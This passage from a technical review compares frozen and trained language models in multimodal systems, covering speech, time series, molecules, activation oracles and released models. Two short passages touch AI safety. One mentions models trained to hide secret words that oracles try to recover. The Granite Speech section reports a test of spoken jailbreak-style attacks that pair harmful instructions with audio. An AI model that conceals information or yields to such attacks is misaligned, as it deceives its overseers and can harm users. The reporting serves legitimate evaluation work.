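Shao and colleagues then trained a second connector for the speaker's voice by adding labels such as "male, happy" to the transcripts that Qwen read. Accuracy at recognizing gender rose from 30.5% to 86.8%, and at recognizing emotion from 46.4% to 71.5%. The training data contained the same kinds of label, so these gains don't show transfer to a new task. The method also depends on how the language model tends to reply. When the researchers told Qwen to chat briefly, its replies left out details such as the speaker's age, so training didn't push the connector to convey them.

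Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, found a way to train on transcription alone and still get other tasks. They trained a speech encoder of about 300 million parameters and kept Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, frozen. For each moment t, the encoder outputs a vector sₜ as wide as a word embedding. The score for vocabulary token v depends on the distance to that token's embedding q_v:

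Z(t, v) = −‖sₜ − q_v‖²

The training loss is lower when the tokens nearest to the vectors spell out the transcript. The system then averages neighboring vectors with the same nearest token into one soft token. Slow and fast speakers therefore produce similar numbers of soft tokens for the same words, about as many as the written text has tokens.

The system, trained only on 960 hours of English transcription, scored 19.97 BLEU on translation into German and 33.74 on translation into Chinese. A pipeline that transcribed the speech and gave Qwen3 the text scored 19.88 and 34.03. The system chose the correct emotion out of four 40.2% of the time, and the pipeline 43.0%. The pipeline had no access to tone of voice, so this level of accuracy can be reached without detecting emotion in the sound.

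Yadav and colleagues also traced much of the tendency toward transcription to one extra soft token that the encoder adds at the start in some versions. The encoder builds this token from the parts of the recording that it matches to no text. The table shows how the token affected German translation. The ordinary linear head replaces the distances with freely learned scores.

| Encoder's scoring | Extra token in training | Extra token in testing | German (BLEU) |
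|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to word embeddings | yes | at the start | 5.80 |
| Distance to word embeddings | yes | at the end | 19.80 |
| Distance to word embeddings | yes | removed | 19.97 |
| Distance to word embeddings | no | none | 19.02 |
| Ordinary linear head | yes | removed | 18.43 |
| Ordinary linear head | no | none | 1.30 |

When every recording begins with the same kind of token, that token seems to contain most of the signal that steers the model toward transcription, and developers can delete the token afterward. Without such a token, the linear head apparently spread this signal across the tokens that also encode the words. Scoring by distance allows less of this spreading.

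Soft tokens don't have to lie very close to word embeddings, however. Removing a separate loss that pulls each vector toward its nearest word made the distances about ten times as large, but the German translation score fell only from 19.97 to 19.69. The drop was larger in the version trained without the extra token, from 19.02 to 15.87. The single-layer connector of Kielian and colleagues produces soft tokens that lie far from any word, so it might also work with instructions other than transcription, the only task they tested.

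*Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with new layers trained only on transcription. With a few examples in the prompt, it translated, simplified and summarized speech, while a fully fine-tuned model often repeated the same tokens. The evidence is three example outputs.

Freezing can't supply an ability that the language model lacks. *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025), a study of extracting specified details from speech, reports that freezing worked badly where the model was weak at the task, and that fine-tuning the model improved results greatly.

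### Time series: does the language model help?

To forecast with a language model, developers usually rescale a time series, cut it into patches of consecutive values and map each patch to a vector as wide as a word embedding. The model processes these vectors, and a trained output layer converts the results into predicted numbers. Time-LLM, a popular method, builds its soft tokens by letting each patch attend to a reduced set of word embeddings. It also adds a description of the series and keeps its LLaMA model completely frozen. Two other methods change GPT-2 slightly, with OneFitsAll training the normalization and position weights and CALF using LoRA.

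*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, then tested simpler versions of each that either removed the language model or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block. Each method was compared with its simpler versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per method. In all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, at least one simpler version had lower error than the original. The same was true in 22 comparisons for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two minutes.

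This count favors the simpler versions, because each method had to beat the best of three rivals. In a stricter, one-to-one comparison using the paper's figures, Time-LLM without its language model had a lower error than the full system in 16 cases and a higher one in nine, with one tie. Tan and colleagues' copy of Time-LLM also did worse than its developers had reported. On the eight datasets with published results, the developers' results were better than those of the best simpler version in nine of 16 comparisons and tied in two. The ablations are still strong evidence that the language model adds little on these benchmarks, but not that it does harm.

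Tan and colleagues also scrambled the order of the input. If the language model helped the system use that order, scrambling should raise errors more with the language model than without it. On one electricity dataset, errors rose by 52% with the full Time-LLM system and by 56% without its language model. On flu data, they rose by 99% with the language model and by 77% without it, so the results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion suggests.

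In another test, they gave CALF's language model random weights. When they trained the model, random weights did at least as well as pretrained ones. When they froze it, the pretrained weights gave lower errors in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by small margins. GPT-2 showed the same pattern on images. A frozen random network can garble its input, so beating one doesn't prove that a pretrained network adds anything.

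Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that the earlier tests were too small. They trained one GPT-2 system on 55 datasets together and tested it on ten of these and on seven others that it had never seen. In the version below, GPT-2 is frozen, and the connector builds soft tokens from word embeddings much as Time-LLM does. The numbers are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

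| Dataset | Frozen, pretrained | Frozen, random weights | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, hourly (ETTh1) | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| Road traffic | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Exchange rates | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Solar power (unseen) | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| Wind (unseen) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| NASDAQ (unseen) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |

By this measure, the pretrained model beat random weights on all 17 datasets and beat the system without a language model on 12, including six of the seven unseen ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps most when the data keep shifting. They also trained a router that could send each patch through GPT-2 or around it. On unseen datasets, the router sent 65 to 84% of patches through GPT-2 when it was pretrained, but only 14 to 26% when its weights were random.

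These results are good evidence that a frozen text model can help in some conditions, but not that it understands numbers. The system also receives a written description of each dataset and statistics about the recent values, and removing the language model presumably removes the benefit of this text too. Qiu and colleagues found that forecasts were noticeably worse without the text, especially on unseen datasets. Replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen3 didn't consistently help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and warns that if an ablation also changes the encoder or the tuning budget, it tests a different system.

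### Molecules

*MolCA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied BLIP-2's design to chemistry. A graph encoder returns one vector per atom, and a Q-Former turns these into soft tokens for Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. The team trained the Q-Former and graph encoder together, first with BLIP-2's three losses and then on descriptions of molecules with Galactica frozen. They then fine-tuned the system for each task, including Galactica, using LoRA in the 1.3-billion-parameter version and updating every weight in a smaller one.

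Galactica also receives each molecule as a SMILES string, a standard notation for writing atoms and bonds as a line of text. On descriptions of molecules, the BLEU score was 38.7 with both inputs, 34.6 with the string alone and 34.5 with the graph alone. For predicting chemical names, adding the graph raised the score from 71.0 to 75.0. The string already specifies which atoms are connected, so the graph probably helps by presenting the same structure in a more usable form.

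MolCA is weak evidence about transfer with a frozen language model, because it was fine-tuned separately for each text-generation task. Its Q-Former and graph encoder did transfer without fine-tuning to two other datasets for matching molecules with descriptions, but those tests used the system from the first stage, before the language model, Galactica, was attached.

### Vectors from inside a language model

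*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's internal vectors. The researchers insert these vectors at placeholder tokens in the prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is a copy of the model under study with LoRA added, so it is not strictly frozen. The vectors already have the right width, and there is no separate encoder.

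The researchers tested the oracles on tasks that differed from those in training and had known answers. For example, the oracles had to recover secret words from models trained to hide them, and biographical facts from models fine-tuned on them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that errors are hard to spot outside such tests, because the answers are plain sentences that don't show how certain the oracle is.

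### Which controls each field has run

A dash in this table means that the studies described above give no result for that control:

| Input | Random weights in the language model | Language model removed | New input removed or scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, photographs, lists | pretrained better on all four tasks when frozen | digits only: 92% with a linear classifier, 98% with frozen GPT-2 | – |
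| Speech | – | transcription only: 4.60% word errors without the model, 4.28% with it | – |
| Time series | pretrained usually better when frozen | mixed results | no consistent difference with and without the model |
| Molecules | – | – | description score falls from 38.7 to 34.6 without the graph |
| Activation vectors | – | – | – |

Random weights are a useful control only when the system has a trained output head, since a frozen language model with random weights can't write sentences. For speech and activation vectors, a blind baseline would be more informative. Researchers could replace the input with silence or an unrelated vector and count how many answers the language model still gets right from the question alone.

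## What released systems freeze

Meta, Microsoft and IBM have all released systems built on a frozen language model, mainly to protect a text model they already offered. All three trained more than small connectors, and Microsoft's trained parts add up to nearly half the size of its language model. Many other developers train the language model itself. Developers seldom publish a frozen and a trained version of the same product, so their choices are weak evidence about which approach gives better answers.

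### Llama 3: new layers around an unchanged text model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta added images, video and speech to its Llama 3 text models. For images, the team followed Flamingo's design and inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth block. In the largest model, these layers add about 100 billion parameters to the original 405 billion.

The team kept the language model's weights frozen throughout. They trained the image encoder and the new layers together on 6 billion captioned images, then on about 500 million images at higher resolution. They kept training the encoder because this improved results, especially at reading text. For video, they also froze the image parts and trained only a resampler that merges frames and another set of cross-attention layers.

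Before fine-tuning on conversations, the team replaced the original language model with its instruction-tuned version and kept the cross-attention layers they had already trained. Because the two versions are closely related and the team trained the cross-attention layers further after the swap, this transfer was much easier than those Kielian and colleagues tried between different models.

Meta's paper gives four reasons for this design:

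- Separate teams can develop the text and vision abilities at the same time.
- It avoids the difficulties of training on text and images together, such as competition between the two kinds of data.
- Performance on text-only tasks can't change.
- High-resolution images don't have to pass through the language model's large feedforward networks.

The paper also reports one comparison between freezing and training, in Meta's reward model, which scores answers so that later training can favor the better ones. Freezing the language part generally made the model's judgments more accurate, especially when they depended on knowledge or writing quality. The paper gives no figures for this, and scoring answers is a different task from writing them.

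Llama 3 takes in speech as soft tokens instead, with nothing inserted into the language model. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter encoder and a connector of about 100 million parameters together on transcription, translation and dialogue. The language model wrote the replies in the dialogue data from transcripts, much as Qwen did for AzeroS. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate was 3.4% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1% with the 70-billion-parameter one, against 4.9% for Whisper. The team kept the language model frozen because tuning it for speech might harm its performance on other tasks, and found that larger models did well without it.

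Meta released the vision models in September 2024, in sizes of 11 and 90 billion parameters. Its *Llama 3.2* (2024) calls them "drop-in replacements" for the matching text models. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* reports slight improvements over those text models in math, reasoning and general knowledge. If the tests contained no images, the scores should have been identical, so the test conditions probably differed.

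An image can change what a model refuses even when the model's weights are frozen, so image prompts still needed safety work. Meta added safety examples to the vision training and released a separate filter for prompts that combine text and images.

### Phi-4-multimodal: a LoRA for each kind of input

*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a Microsoft system built on a frozen 3.8-billion-parameter language model. Prompts with images use one LoRA, and prompts with speech or other audio use another. Each kind of input also has its own encoder and a two-layer MLP connector. The training had seven stages:

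| Stage | Training data | Encoder | Connector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision 1 | captions | frozen | trained | not yet used |
| Vision 2 | all image pre-training data | trained | trained | not yet used |
| Vision 3 | instructions with single images | trained | trained | trained |
| Vision 4 | instructions with several images or video | frozen | trained | trained |
| Speech 1 | about 2 million hours of transcribed speech | trained | trained | not yet used |
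| Speech 2 | about 100 million audio instruction samples | frozen | trained | trained |
| Vision with speech | mainly spoken questions about images | vision only | vision only | vision only |

After the first stage of speech training, Microsoft's system could only transcribe, much like AzeroS when trained on transcripts. Microsoft addressed this limitation in the second stage with varied instructions and a LoRA.

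The report argues for freezing mainly because tuning the language model for images or sound often weakens its text ability. A developer who wants good results on every kind of input then has to install several models, which is difficult on devices with little memory. Cross-attention layers would also preserve the text model, but the report argues that they do worse on image benchmarks than full tuning.

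The added parts have about 1.73 billion parameters in total, or 46% of the language model's size. The two LoRAs account for 370 and 460 million, and the encoders and connectors for the other 900 million. This fits the results from Idefics2, where a frozen model did better with more trainable weights added to it.

Microsoft says Phi-4-multimodal performs about as well as fully tuned systems, based on comparisons with other companies' models. It averaged 72.0 on 15 image and video benchmarks, compared with 68.7 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL and 73.3 for the larger one. It beat the smaller Qwen model by 8.1 points on MMMU's college-level questions and trailed it by 4.4 on questions about infographics. These results show that a system with a frozen base can be competitive, but they don't measure how much freezing lowers accuracy, because the systems also have different language models and training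 data.

### Granite Speech: a LoRA that is off for text

*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's Granite Speech 3.3. The team first trained a speech encoder separately to transcribe speech. They then froze it and trained a Q-Former together with a rank-64 LoRA on transcription and translation, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged. The Q-Former works on short windows, as in SALMONN, and produces ten soft tokens per second. The average word error rate across nine test sets was 8.4% with the Q-Former and 8.6% with an MLP.

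When a prompt includes a recording, the program turns on the encoder, the Q-Former and the LoRA. Otherwise it runs the ordinary Granite text model. *IBM Granite 3.3* states that text performance therefore mirrors that of the original model. To ask a question about a recording, the user first requests a transcript and then gives it to the text model in a second call, which uses the same copy of the language model. The disadvantages are the extra call and the loss of anything the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice.

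Safety was another reason for the design. Saon and colleagues argue that models trained jointly on text and audio may be vulnerable to spoken attacks that would fail in writing. They tested their system by pairing harmful written instructions with noise or speech. The system repeated the instructions and transcribed any speech, but never carried the instructions out. They conclude that the system keeps the text model's strong refusal behavior.

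Repeating a harmful request isn't the same as refusing it, though. More likely, this system does little except transcribe and translate. IBM's *Granite-Speech-4.1-2B*, the model card for an April 2026 successor, supports this by reporting that the model transcribes when given an unfamiliar prompt, which it describes as a safety benefit. The same behavior was a fault in SALMONN and AzeroS, which were supposed to follow new instructions.

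The 2026 model was again trained with a Q-Former and a LoRA, but its language model is an intermediate version of a base model rather than a finished chat model, so turning off the LoRA would not give users a ready text assistant. According to zeromodels' *Run Granite Speech with Keras 3*, a third-party conversion of the Granite 4.0 speech model, text-only prompts still use the plain language model. But zeromodels' *Run Granite Speech Plus with Keras 3* reports that the LoRA in the 4.1 "Plus" version is permanently merged, so it can't be switched off.

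IBM uses a similar switch for images. Its *Granite Vision* documentation describes version 4.1 as a LoRA for a Granite text model. The serving program, vLLM, applies the LoRA to requests with images and uses the base model for the rest. vLLM's documentation shows that the connectors are Q-Formers that work on small windows of the image. Their outputs enter the language model at eight layers. The Q-Former is thus still in use in 2026, but it now compresses each window separately instead of summarizing the whole image in 32 vectors.

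### Developers who train the language model

Among open-weight models, training the language model seems to be more common than freezing it. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* names LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and Molmo among the families that generally train it. Developers usually train the connector alone and then unfreeze everything, as *LFM2 Technical Report* also describes. They keep the pretrained parts frozen at first because a connector with random weights sends meaningless vectors to the language model, and training the whole system on these could damage the pretrained parts for no benefit.

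Two reports from late 2026 describe longer training schedules. *Granite Docling V2* (2026) presents IBM models that convert pictures of pages into DocLang, a markup language that records a document's text and structure. Training starts with captions, continues with document pages and fine-tuning, and ends with reinforcement learning. IBM also pruned the larger model's language model and used distillation to make it faster, so the system doesn't preserve the original text model. Preserving it would have had little value, because the models perform only one task and their output is in a new language.

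Google trained *EmbeddingGemma 2*, a search model, on about 300 billion tokens of text pairs, then on about 2.6 trillion tokens that also included images, audio and video. It trained the backbone throughout and the image encoder in the multimodal stages, but kept the audio encoder frozen. That audio encoder is identical to the one in two Gemma 4 models. Llama 3's speech system did the opposite, training the encoder and freezing the language model.

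Some developers mix the inputs from an early stage of training instead of adding them to a finished text model. Saon and colleagues give Google's Gemini as an example. They write that such models become fluent in both speech and text, while systems like their own need a separate program to speak. But they argue that models trained on mixed inputs can do less with a spoken prompt than with the same prompt in writing, because developers have far more instruction data for text.

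In 2025, Soule and Bergmann wrote that IBM was exploring a design with audio at every training stage. But the speech model IBM released in April 2026 still added speech to a pretrained text model. IBM may have chosen this design as much for timing or cost as for any test result.

Developers of closed models publish much less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares Meta's video results with those of Gemini and GPT-4 models, but can say only that these rivals "potentially" used several kinds of input from pre-training onward. It also notes that little is publicly known about the size of GPT-4 or Claude 3. High scores from such systems aren't evidence for or against freezing when outsiders don't know which parts the developer froze.

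### Reasons other than accuracy

In IBM's 2026 range, whether the language model stays frozen depends on what the model is for. Granite Vision can run as a LoRA on an unchanged text model, while Granite Docling V2 changes the language model. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* explains that businesses tend to combine several specialized models, so a document reader doesn't also have to be a good general assistant.

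A single model can serve both text and images whether or not its language model was frozen, although this is a common argument for freezing. One trained model, EmbeddingGemma 2, needs only 271 million of its 744 million parameters for text, because users can leave out the encoders. Freezing has a clearer advantage when customers already depend on a particular text model, because the developer doesn't have to repeat its safety tests for text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* recommends freezing for adding images to text models already in use. Its trained module is 0.007% of the size of the largest language model tested.

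Training compute varies widely among frozen systems. IBM trained the encoder of Granite Speech 4.1 for 26 days and the Q-Former and LoRA for four, using eight H100 processors. The Q-Former and LoRA therefore took 768 processor-hours, while Llama 3.2's vision models took 2.02 million. Llama 3.2's vision parts add roughly 3 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter language model and 20 billion to a 70-billion one. IBM's article on Llama 3.2 calls its training remarkably efficient, but misleadingly compares it with a system whose image parts make up 0.04% of its weights. Freezing saves the most compute when the new parts and the training set are small.

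Inserted layers can make running the system either cheaper or more expensive. An average image in Llama 3's training data had 2,308 tokens, and the accompanying text had 192. With soft tokens, all 2,500 would pass through the 405-billion-parameter model. With cross-attention, only the 192 text tokens do, although each also passes through the 100 billion parameters in the new layers. Multiplying tokens by parameters gives

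- soft tokens: 2,500 × 405 billion ≈ 1,010 trillion
- cross-attention: 192 × 505 billion ≈ 97 trillion

By this rough count, which leaves out the encoder and the attention scores, cross-attention needs about a tenth as much computation as soft tokens to process the prompt. But each word of the answer uses 505 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, about 25% more. Soft tokens could therefore need less computation overall for a small image followed by a long answer. Text-only prompts don't need the inserted layers, but a server that also handles images has to keep those layers in memory.

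A server that uses one copy of the model for text and other inputs can't merge a LoRA into the weights, because only some requests use it. Unmerged, the audio LoRA in Phi-4-multimodal adds about 12% to the number of language-model weights used for each token.
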